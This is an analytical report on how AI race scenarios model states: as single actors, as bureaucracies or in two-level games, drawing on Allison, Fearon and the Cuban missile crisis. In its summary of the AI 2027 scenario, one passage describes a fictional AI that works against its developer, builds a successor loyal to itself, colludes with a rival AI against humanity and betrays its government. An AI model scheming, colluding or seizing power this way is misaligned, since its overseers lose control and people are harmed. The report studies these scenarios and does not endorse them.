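# Single-Actor, Bureaucratic and Two-Level-Game Models of the State in AI Scenarios

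## What it means to treat a state as one actor

AI scenarios often contain sentences like "China learns of the training run and decides to strike." A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model, and here the Chinese government discovers one in a rival country and attacks to stop it. The sentence treats China as one actor, but different people would learn of the run, decide to strike and carry out the attack. An analyst in the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, might learn of the run, or an engineer at a Chinese AI company might guess at it from an American rival's chip purchases. Someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether the run mattered. Xi Jinping and a few colleagues at the top of the Communist Party would probably make the decision, using whatever information those people had passed up to them. Units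 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would then carry out the strike, most likely with plans and weapons they already had.

Political scientists have several rival models of what happens inside a government when "a state" acts. The simplest ignores the people inside the government and treats the country as a single decision-maker. This is often sensible, and nobody could write about world politics without doing it some of the time, but it is hard to know when it changes the forecast.

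### Scenarios and their single-actor sentences

An AI scenario is a structured account of how advanced AI might develop and how governments and companies would respond. Some scenarios are stories told month by month, and others are sets of branches that split at some key decision. Some are formal game-theory models in which two or more players choose, for instance, how much safety to give up for speed. Others are tabletop exercises in which people play the decision-makers and talk through an unfolding crisis.

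In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the first two forms. Their story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and then splits into two endings. They drew on background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, and they concede that much of the result is guesswork. The summary contains the sentence "China steals the model weights" (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model). In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of the scenario's co-authors has China "wake up" and steal them.

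Writers also treat the United States as one actor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, describes two possible worlds for the year 2028. In the worse one, "America has chosen not to act" against Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips. Someone might make that choice, but the same inaction could also result from a bill stalling in a congressional committee or an export-control office having too few inspectors. In neither case would anyone have chosen inaction on the country's behalf.

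*AI 2027* also shows how easily a writer can switch between models without saying so. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials decide whether to race on or slow down, and the summary notes that they stand to lose power if they slow the research. This explains the decision by the interests of particular officials and executives. The summary mentions no such people on the Chinese side, only a China that knows it is behind, steals, and is a few months away. Portraying the American government as divided and China as a single actor may reflect what information was available more than any difference between the two countries.

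### The parts of the model

The single-actor model, which political scientists also call the unitary rational actor model, assumes that a state has one set of goals and beliefs and picks the option that best serves those goals. Graham Allison named it Model I. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) divides the model into four parts: the state's goals, chiefly security and other national interests; the options it sees; a single estimate of each option's consequences; and the choice of the option whose consequences rank highest by those goals.

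Let u(c) be the value the state places on a consequence c, and p(c | a) the probability it gives to c if it takes option a. The state takes the option with the largest sum of p(c | a)u(c) over all consequences. This assumes that the state has one u, one p and one menu of options, whereas a real cabinet meeting has several of each.

Treating a state as one actor combines the assumption that it is unified with the assumption that it is rational. A scenario writer can keep the first and drop the second, since a unified government may still badly underrate the danger of the AI it is building. Conversely, two agencies may each act sensibly given their own goals and together produce a result that neither wanted. People often dispute whether leaders would behave rationally in an AI race. They pay less attention to whether a single leader's calculation would determine what the state does, which is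 where the models in this report differ.

Analysts mostly use Model I to reason backwards. They assume that a nation acted to achieve a goal, and look for a goal that the act would have served well. Allison's example was the *New York Times* asking in 1967 why the Soviet Union was spending heavily on missile defences while seeking better relations with the United States. He pointed out that this is puzzling only if one consistent actor chose both policies. If different Soviet organisations were behind them, there may be nothing to reconcile. Forecasters reason forwards, working out what the state wants and then predicting the act that best secures it. They expect a state to become less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow and more likely as they shrink, which is the basis of most thinking about deterrence. Allison thought the assumption of a single actor was "a productive shorthand"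 for many purposes, but complained that analysts had stopped noticing they were making it.

### The missile crisis and the three alternatives

His test case was the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and two days later aides told President John F. Kennedy. He gathered some fifteen advisers, a group known as the ExCom, who spent most of a week weighing six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and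 privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even".

Allison explained the blockade three times, once with each of three models. He had picked a case that should favour the single-actor model, since a small group was deciding in secret with the country's survival at stake. He reasoned that if organisations and internal bargaining still shaped the outcome there, they deserve attention in calmer times too. The argument has some force, though it rests on one episode.

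In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) introduced the alternatives to Model I by asking readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most viewers would assume, as Model I does, that a single player chooses each side's moves, but some patterns of play would suggest that more than one does.

In Allison's organisational model (Model II), state action is the output of large organisations following established routines. He developed the model in the 1969 article and in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. In the chessboard analogy, each organisation in a loose alliance would move its own pieces by a fixed procedure.

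The bureaucratic-politics model, Graham Allison's Model III, comes from the same two works and holds that state action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and power. In chess terms, several players share control of one side's pieces and bargain over each move, so one player may accept the loss of a knight because it leaves his own rook guarding the palace.

The two-level game came later, in Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In this model, a leader bargains abroad and at home at the same time, and a deal must be acceptable in both negotiations. Putnam also proposed that anyone who uses "the state" to mean its central decision-makers should treat it as a plural and write "the state, they".

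None of these models is a settled theory. Allison himself asked readers to take "model" to mean a conceptual scheme and did not claim to have a tested theory. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Bendor and Hammond examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Allison rewrote the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, using new evidence that included tape recordings of the meetings, and renamed Model II "organizational behavior". The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The models' fame is therefore poor evidence that they forecast well. Analysts can use them more modestly, to decide where to look and to check what they have left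 out.

### Who could stand behind "the United States" and "China"

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the main candidates are these.

| Kind of body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | The president and White House staff, including the National Security Council staff | Xi Jinping as general secretary, with the Politburo Standing Committee |
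| Security agencies | CIA, National Security Agency, FBI | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security |
| Technical evaluators | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); national laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Economic ministries and regulators | Commerce Department, which administers export controls on chips; Treasury | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration |
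| Military | Department of Defense and the armed services | The PLA, under the Central Military Commission |
| Legislature or party organs | Congress, with a special role for the Senate in treaties | The party's Central Committee and its commissions; the National People's Congress |
| States or provinces | State governments, California and New York above all | Governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang, among others |
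| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI; the chip designer Nvidia | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI; the chip designer Huawei |

The American and Chinese institutions correspond less closely than they appear to in a table. Xi heads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, so he leads several of the Chinese institutions listed. An American president commands the armed forces and appoints the heads of the agencies, but members of Congress answer to their own voters.

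The people and organizations grouped under "China" may not all want the same thing. Anthropic describes China's AI companies as under the party's "jurisdiction and control", yet the same paper reports that executives at leading Chinese labs have openly complained of chip shortages and blamed American export controls, while those calling the controls futile seem to be mostly officials and state media. This is weak evidence of a division, because Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls, and because people who disagree in public may still obey the same order in private. Still, a forecaster who writes "China believes the controls have failed" has chosen one set of Chinese views over another.

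### What the choice of model does to a forecast

Suppose the United States and China are considering a deal to stop training AI systems above an agreed size for a set number of months, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the deal takes effect.

With one actor per state, she needs to estimate the probability that the United States prefers a halt to carrying on, and the same probability for China. If each is 50 percent and, for simplicity, the two are independent, the chance that both prefer a halt is 25 percent. Suppose she then decides that people at home could block the deal after the leaders agree, and that it has a 60 percent chance of surviving this stage in each country. Her estimates of what the leaders want are unchanged, but the chance of a deal is now 9 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figures are invented, and the drop comes entirely from including domestic opposition,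 which the version with one actor per state cannot represent.

Modelling a state as several actors can raise the estimated odds that it agrees to a halt, as well as lower them. A single actor that judges a halt to be against its interests will never sign one, but a divided government might if foreign pressure gives the faction that already wanted a halt enough influence to prevail. Putnam built his article around a 1978 economic summit where, on his account, something like this happened in several governments at once. So a forecaster cannot simply take the single-actor estimate and lower it to account for internal disagreement. She has to consider what each person wants, and every person she adds requires another probability estimate, often based on poor information, especially about China.

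The choice of model also limits which events a scenario can contain. AI 2027 draws the lesson that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. That list is close to complete if each country is a single actor, but a model with many actors inside each country allows other endings. A legislature could reject a deal that the leaders have signed, or a military programme could continue because nobody with the authority to stop it knows that it exists.

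Some months after the halt agreement is signed, American intelligence might detect a large training run at a Chinese data centre. In a single-actor scenario, China has cheated, and retaliation naturally follows. In a scenario with more than one actor, the Chinese government may have meant to comply but failed to make a company or a provincial government do so, which Putnam called involuntary defection. The United States might then do better to hold off and help the Chinese government enforce the agreement, if it could tell this case from deliberate cheating. Putnam warned that telling them apart is hard, because a government that has cheated on purpose has every reason to claim that it lost control.

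## The case for one actor per state

Most writers on a US–China AI race know that governments contain people who disagree, but many still treat each country as a single decision-maker. This is defensible because an analyst can solve a two-player game exactly, and because competition between countries may leave officials so little choice that it hardly matters which of them prevails.

### Who uses the model

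*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the single-actor model in its plainest form. It argues that countries will deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close, and it treats each state as a unit that watches, judges and strikes.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explicitly model states as rational, well-informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They do not argue for this assumption. They aim to show that people who want the United States to race should oppose a race on their own premises, and if the argument for racing assumes unified, rational states, a critic may assume them too.

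In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He therefore wants the United States to build a lead, use part of that lead to make the technology safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. American companies make some choices early in his account, but he expects a government project to take over the leading work.

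His plan also needs the United States to keep the same aims for years, and a country that acts as a single actor at any given moment can still change its aims after an election. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. An American government with a lead might therefore never use any of it to work on safety.

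Rendall and colleagues also mostly write about "the United States" and "China" as single actors, but they distinguish between actors on the American side. They think that China is not obviously racing, and that the American technology industry does much of the lobbying for the idea that it is. They also point out that the US government has loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a country determined to win. They worry that Americans who stand to gain will talk China into a race it had not joined.

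RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on security policy, has published several studies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two of them, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), analyse formal games between two countries.

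*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, contains eight scenarios. A summary reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", AGI development is decentralised and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. This last scenario treats the whole world as one actor, which is a bigger simplification than treating each state as one.

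In AI 2027, by contrast, hawks in the Communist Party persuade China's general secretary in 2026 to back AI fully, though he had distrusted software companies. The government brings the country's AI researchers together under its leading AI company, DeepCent, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's AI system Agent-2. Each system in the Agent series does more of the research needed to build the next. That autumn OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks this to the press. The American government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

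If the committee keeps using Agent-4, it builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The American and Chinese AI systems later strike a deal at humanity's expense, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The United States keeps its lead and reaches a deal with China. DeepCent's AI betrays the Chinese government in the process, and the Communist Party eventually loses power.

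| Work | American actors who make choices | Chinese actors who make choices | Does disagreement inside a country change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, deterrence argument | One | One | No |
| Katzke and Futerman | One | One | Not whether it races, though whoever controls the AI afterwards could seize power |
| Aschenbrenner | Companies at first, then one government project | One | No |
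| Abraham and colleagues | One | One | No |
| Root | One | One | No |
| Pavel and colleagues, the three scenarios above | One country, with few or many developers | One country | No, though the number of developers does |
| Rendall and colleagues | Mostly one, plus an industry lobby | One | Partly, in the United States |
| AI 2027 | Company leaders, safety staff, a whistleblower, the president, a committee | Mainly the general secretary, with party hawks and spies | Yes, in the United States |

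Strategy papers and formal models mostly treat each state as a single actor, but AI 2027, probably the best-known AI scenario, does not. Tabletop exercises are another exception. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, for example, participants play the separate members of a National Security Council committee.

The exceptions in the table all give the United States more internal politics than China. AI 2027 gives its Chinese side some, since the hawks have to win over the general secretary, but no Chinese committee vote decides the ending. When the party falls, it is because of its AI system and not a quarrel among officials. Rendall and colleagues likewise describe an American lobby but no Chinese one. This may again reflect the authors' greater knowledge of American politics.

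### Pressure from outside

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known argument for leaving out domestic politics. Waltz argued that because no world government protects states from one another, each has to look after its own survival, and those that do it badly fall behind or copy the ones that do it well. He compared states to firms in a market. An economist can predict that competition will push prices down without knowing how any firm's board makes decisions, and Waltz thought rivalry between great powers worked in a similar way. His argument allows for some irrational governments, as long as competition puts them at a disadvantage.

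If he is right, disagreements over AI inside Washington or Beijing matter less than they seem to. Suppose a cautious faction wins in one country, which slows down while the other continues. As the gap widens, the cautious officials come under pressure to reverse course, and if they refuse, their successors may do so. Within a few years the country is doing roughly what it would have done if the other faction had won at the start.

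I find this argument more convincing over decades than over months. It assumes that governments have time to notice they have fallen behind and correct it, but many AI scenarios depend on a single decision at a particular moment. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome permanently, a country that chose badly can't correct its mistake. Waltz also warned that his theory explained recurring patterns, such as great powers balancing against the strongest among them, but would not predict a particular state's policy in a particular year, which is usually what scenario writers need.

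### What bargaining between two unified states can explain

James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) supplies a different defence. War destroys lives and money, so two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would do damage worth a to A and b to B, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. A expects p − a from a war and B expects 1 − p − b. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on a settlement in that range.

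Leaders may start wars because they are irrational, or because the costs fall on other people. Fearon set both possibilities aside to see how much he could explain without them. He found two main reasons why unified, rational states might still fight. Each state may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it. Or the states may find a settlement that both prefer to war, but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

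The second problem is especially relevant to AI because it arises when one side expects to become much stronger. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 in each of the next two years. The stronger country would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but its rival is growing, and next year that chance will be only 10 percent. The winner of a war today would keep everything in both years, and the stronger country would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Attacking now is therefore worth 120 to it (70 percent of 200, minus 20). If it waits, its rival can offer it at most 100 this year and will have no reason to offer it anything next year, so it does better by attacking. The rival would promise it a share of next year's 100 to avoid the war, but nobody could hold the rival to that promise.

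A country about to build superintelligence could be in the growing country's position. It might sincerely offer to share the benefits, but its rival might still doubt that it would honor the offer once it no longer had to. The halt agreement could fail for the same reason, or because each government hid how far its research had got. Neither explanation requires a stubborn senator or a disobedient general, so a deal's failure is not in itself evidence that domestic politics caused it.

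The strength of this mechanism depends on how much power would shift. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, the country that fell behind could still threaten nuclear retaliation and would have less reason to attack early.

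### Fewer guesses and fewer people in the room

Defenders also argue that a simpler model is easier to test. If an analyst models ten officials, each either for or against a halt, there are 1,024 possible line-ups. She can find one to explain almost any outcome after the event, but she will rarely have the evidence to pick the right one beforehand. A two-player model gives a definite prediction that others can check, and if it is wrong, they can see which assumption caused the error.

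Another defence is that governments act more like a single actor in a crisis. When the stakes are high, time is short and secrecy matters, a leader tends to make decisions with a few advisers rather than through the wider government. AI scenarios often have all of these features, and in both Aschenbrenner's scenario and AI 2027 the American government takes firmer control of AI development as superintelligence approaches. The single-actor model might therefore fit the last months of a race quite well, even if it fits ordinary chip regulation badly. This doesn't settle how far leaders can make everyone else obey, and Allison thought that organisations and bargaining had shaped even the Cuban missile crisis.

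### The halt-or-race game

Katzke and Futerman give a simple example of how a state concerned only with survival might decide to race. American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They decide to build because it carries the lower risk.

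This treats the 20 percent as fixed. If China is building mainly because it expects the Americans to build, an American halt would reduce that figure. Below 10 percent, the same reasoning favours holding back. To account for this, the analyst needs a game in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Each country either halts or races without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives one country's payoffs under three sets of assumptions, and the other country's payoffs mirror them. The first two columns are invented for illustration, and the third contains Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

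| Outcome for this country | Racing is fairly safe | Racing is dangerous | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It halts alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the other halting above which it should halt | None is high enough | 1/2 | 1/9 |

In the first column, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to halt does not help, because each country would do best by breaking its promise while the other kept its own.

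In the second column, racing alone is worth less than halting together. Let q be the chance that the other country halts. Halting is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so halting is better when q is above one half. Both countries halting and both racing are now stable outcomes, since neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and argue that an AI race is one because it risks war, loss of control and the destruction of a country's own political system.

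They add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game's structure does stay the same, but a weaker preference means a country needs much more trust before it halts. With their own payoffs, a country should halt if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. If the payoff for both halting in the second column falls from 3 to 2.1, the country needs to be more than 90 percent sure. A government that is barely persuaded of the dangers would need extremely good verification before it stopped.

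Their third danger, the end of liberal democracy, is also hard to reconcile with the single-actor assumption. They count it as a loss to the United States, but they also say that the few people in control of a superintelligence would gain enormous power over everyone else in the country. Those people might therefore not regard it as a loss. If they decide whether to race, the model should use their payoffs rather than those of "the United States".

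People can also easily lose track of who the players are. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will, and points out that "they" might be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. The first three are companies and the last is a country. A treaty between two governments might end a race between countries, but the American government could in principle stop a race between American companies by itself.

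### Two RAND versions of the race

In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

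A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c and a coordination game if the gain is smaller. In the coordination game, both countries would like to go slowly together, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

The same payoffs also determine how much a country must trust the other before holding back is the better choice. If k is the gain from accelerating, then holding back is better by c − k when the other country also holds back. When the other accelerates, holding back is worse by k, since the danger is there anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q, the probability that the other country holds back, is greater than k/c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, k is 2. If c is 1, no amount of trust is enough. If c is 3, the country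 must believe there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will hold back, and if c is 6, more than one third.

Restraint may look worse in this model than it is, because the cost c is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country that slows down while its rival accelerates therefore makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless project added to the danger.

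They also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Let C be a country's payoff in each round before AGI arrives if both hold back, and F its payoff if it accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when C − F is greater than (k − c)(1 − p)/p. If k exceeds c by 1, C must exceed F by more than about 0.11 when p is 0.9, but by more than 4 when p is 0.2. So the closer AGI seems, the harder it is to keep both countries at the slower pace. If countries can respond to each other's past behaviour, a threat to accelerate forever after any violation can also sustain restraint, provided AGI is far enough off and each can detect what the other is doing.

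Root also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but his players can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet both countries end up choosing sabotage. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he concludes that shared danger could make restraint rational. Repeated play can support restraint in their model, but it adds to the instability in his. Even when each state is treated as a single actor, the forecast therefore depends heavily on which moves and payoffs the analyst allows.

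Both papers leave companies out as players. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries guide their firms' choices, and they suggest that future work could add private firms. RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which publicised their study in December 2025, described a choice facing the United States and China but did not mention this assumption.

Their model does help show when the assumption is harmless. Three American officials might agree that k is 2 but disagree about the danger. If they put c at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, all three favour acceleration, and it makes no difference who wins the argument. If they put it at 1, 3 and 6, and all see an even chance that China will hold back, the first two would accelerate and the third would not, so the forecast depends on who has the final say. A forecaster can therefore use one actor per state when everyone with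 real influence would make the same choice, even if for different reasons.

She can also include some of the rival's internal politics in q. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Xi Jinping would choose to halt, but only a 50 percent chance that Chinese companies and agencies would comply if he did. Then q is 45 percent, and in the second column of the earlier table the United States should race. This keeps the game simple, but q no longer separates deliberate cheating from involuntary defection.

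### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging the data centres. Because the state expects this, it does not try.

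The argument follows from Fearon's problem of shifting power. A rival that expects to be at another country's mercy next year has a strong reason to act this year, even if the project's owners have no hostile plans, since they might lose control of what they build. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that a country can race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know how far the project has got, or think they can still win. They conclude that countries should agree to verified limits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

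Suppose a country would gain 10 from being the only one with superintelligence and lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project. It will go ahead if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is below one half. To succeed, the rival has to discover the project in time, recognise how dangerous it is, decide to attack and carry out the attack effectively. A single-actor model treats these four steps as one, in which the state sees the threat and responds. If each step instead has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, sabotage has a 41 percent chance of succeeding, and the first country is no longer deterred.

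Critics have questioned most of these steps without mentioning bureaucracy. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They allow that either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself very rapidly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind the scheme is not credible.

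Internal division is most likely to affect the step from discovery to decision. Intelligence analysts or engineers will probably be the ones to detect a dangerous training run, while the political leaders who can order an attack will have little technical knowledge. Those leaders have to believe the warning quickly, because if committees take three months to pass it on, the run may already have finished. Division could also make an attack more likely, for instance if a cyber unit already had access to the data centre and permission to use it.

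The country being deterred also has to act as a single decision-maker, because a threat of sabotage works only if whoever takes it seriously can stop the project. An American president might believe a Chinese threat and want a project stopped, while the executives running it think they are weeks from success and that China is bluffing.

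## The case for organisations that follow routines

Allison's organisational model, Model II, holds that what a government does depends mostly on what its organisations already know how to do. A president who believed the Chinese threat and wanted the project stopped would need lawyers to find a law that let her close a data centre, officials to work out which data centres mattered, and inspectors to go and check. They might all agree with her and still do the job slowly or badly, because they would be using procedures they had learned for other work.

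### How the model works

No leader can follow every problem a government faces, so governments divide the problems among organisations and give each the power to handle its share. Each organisation largely decides for itself what to notice and how to respond, which Allison saw as a drawback that comes with specialist attention. Its staff get most of their information through their own channels, and their working goals tend to be to avoid certain outcomes, such as losing money or people.

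Large numbers of people can act together reliably only if they follow standard procedures. Allison compared this to American football, where eleven players run a play they have rehearsed and the quarterback only chooses which one. Political leaders, like the quarterback, can pick from the plans their organisations have practised, and sometimes combine them, but they can rarely get a new one during a crisis. In 1914 the Russian army had a plan for full mobilisation but not for partial mobilisation, so Tsar Nicholas II had to choose between full mobilisation and none.

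When no procedure fits, people look for a new response, starting close to the problem and then close to what they already do. Allison credited much of his approach to Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. Simon argued that people with limited time choose the first option that is good enough instead of comparing them all, which he called satisficing. Suppose officials have three possible responses, worth 4, 6 and 9, and examine them in that order until they find one worth at least 5. They will choose the one worth 6 and never examine the one worth 9, which a single rational actor would have picked. To predict their choice, an analyst has to know where they start looking and what they would settle for, as well as what each response is worth.

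Allison also drew on Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a study of how businesses make decisions. In their account, a firm with conflicting goals deals with them one at a time, as different departments take up different problems. Managers also avoid uncertainty where they can, often by preparing for a few standard situations. Allison found the same habit in the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, whose pilots trained to fight enemy aircraft even though a war like Vietnam was more likely to require support for ground troops. He conceded that government work is less routine than a firm's and harder to measure.

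The model's simplest forecast is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. Allison allowed for sharp changes after a disaster, during long periods of budget cuts, or when leaders who want change have a lot of new money to spend. He presented all of this as tendencies with many exceptions. Bendor and Hammond argue that several of the model's key propositions are logically wrong.

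Model II might have improved some Cold War forecasts. American intelligence overestimated how many bombers the Soviet Union would build in the 1950s and, later, how many intercontinental missiles. Allison pointed out that the Soviet air force had little influence within the military, and that until 1960 the army controlled the missiles and was mainly interested in Europe. But he already knew which organisations had mattered when he offered this explanation.

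### The Cuban evidence

Kennedy's choice of a blockade depended partly on when American officials found the missiles, and Allison attributed that timing to organisational routines. On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent in Cuba saw the back of a strategic missile, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. A week later the heads of the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Shipping analysts had recorded that two Soviet ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky cargo, but attached no special importance to this. Castro's pilot had boasted after a night's drinking that Cuba had atomic weapons, but the report of his remark was still in Florida among a thousand other refugee reports.

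On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. The CIA and the Air Force then argued about whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight took place on 14 October, 32 days after the agent's sighting. Allison thought most of the earlier delays were reasonable. Getting the agent's report out faster, for instance, would have endangered him and his contacts. Allison's account of the final ten days is less certain because it relies partly on intelligence officials' guesses about what happened.

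The proposed air strike shows how a prepared plan can limit a leader's options. Kennedy wanted to destroy the missiles and little else. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and proposed bombing airfields, storage depots and artillery as well. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners thought they had to bomb a wide area. In the second week, after Kennedy had announced the blockade, analysts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, and the planners drew up the smaller strike he had asked for.

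Later research makes the Air Force's caution look more sensible, because a small strike would have been riskier than Kennedy's advisers knew. Dobbs (2008) found in *One Minute to Midnight* that American intelligence badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and failed to recognise the nuclear warhead bunkers in its photographs.

The Soviet crews who built the missile sites left them uncovered and laid them out in the same pattern as sites at home, so American analysts recognised them from the air. In his 1971 book, Allison treated this as hard to explain with the single-actor model, since the same government had taken great care to ship the missiles in secret. The organisational explanation is that different people did the two jobs. Soviet intelligence officers helped plan the shipping, whereas the missile crews had never camouflaged a site in the Soviet Union and had no routine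 for it.

Soviet participants later complicated this explanation. General Anatoly Gribkov, whom the General Staff sent to inspect the sites, recalled that a senior politician had wrongly assured the leadership that Cuba's forests would hide the missiles. The crews also had a deadline in early November, and working under covers in the tropical heat would have slowed them. So bad advice and a choice between speed and secrecy explain some of what Allison attributed to routine.

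The Soviet air defences are a better example of an order failing to reach the people who had to carry it out. Khrushchev had anti-aircraft missiles installed first to shoot down any U-2 that came to look. The missiles were working by 14 October and their crews saw the plane, but the crews apparently had standing orders to fire only if attacked, and they let it pass.

Allison's evidence about the US Navy is mixed. Kennedy reportedly ordered the blockade line moved closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison concluded that the Navy had never moved the line, based on where it boarded one ship, but he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative. His account of a quarrel at Navy headquarters relies less on inference. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the head of the Navy, Admiral George Anderson, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions.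 Anderson waved the Navy's regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there.

Allison also repeated the standard story that Soviet ships heading for the blockade stopped on 24 October, just as a clash seemed certain. Dobbs plotted the ships' positions and found that no such confrontation had taken place. Early on 23 October, Khrushchev had ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back, and by the following morning they were at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. Dobbs lists the 1999 edition of Allison's book among the works that got this wrong.

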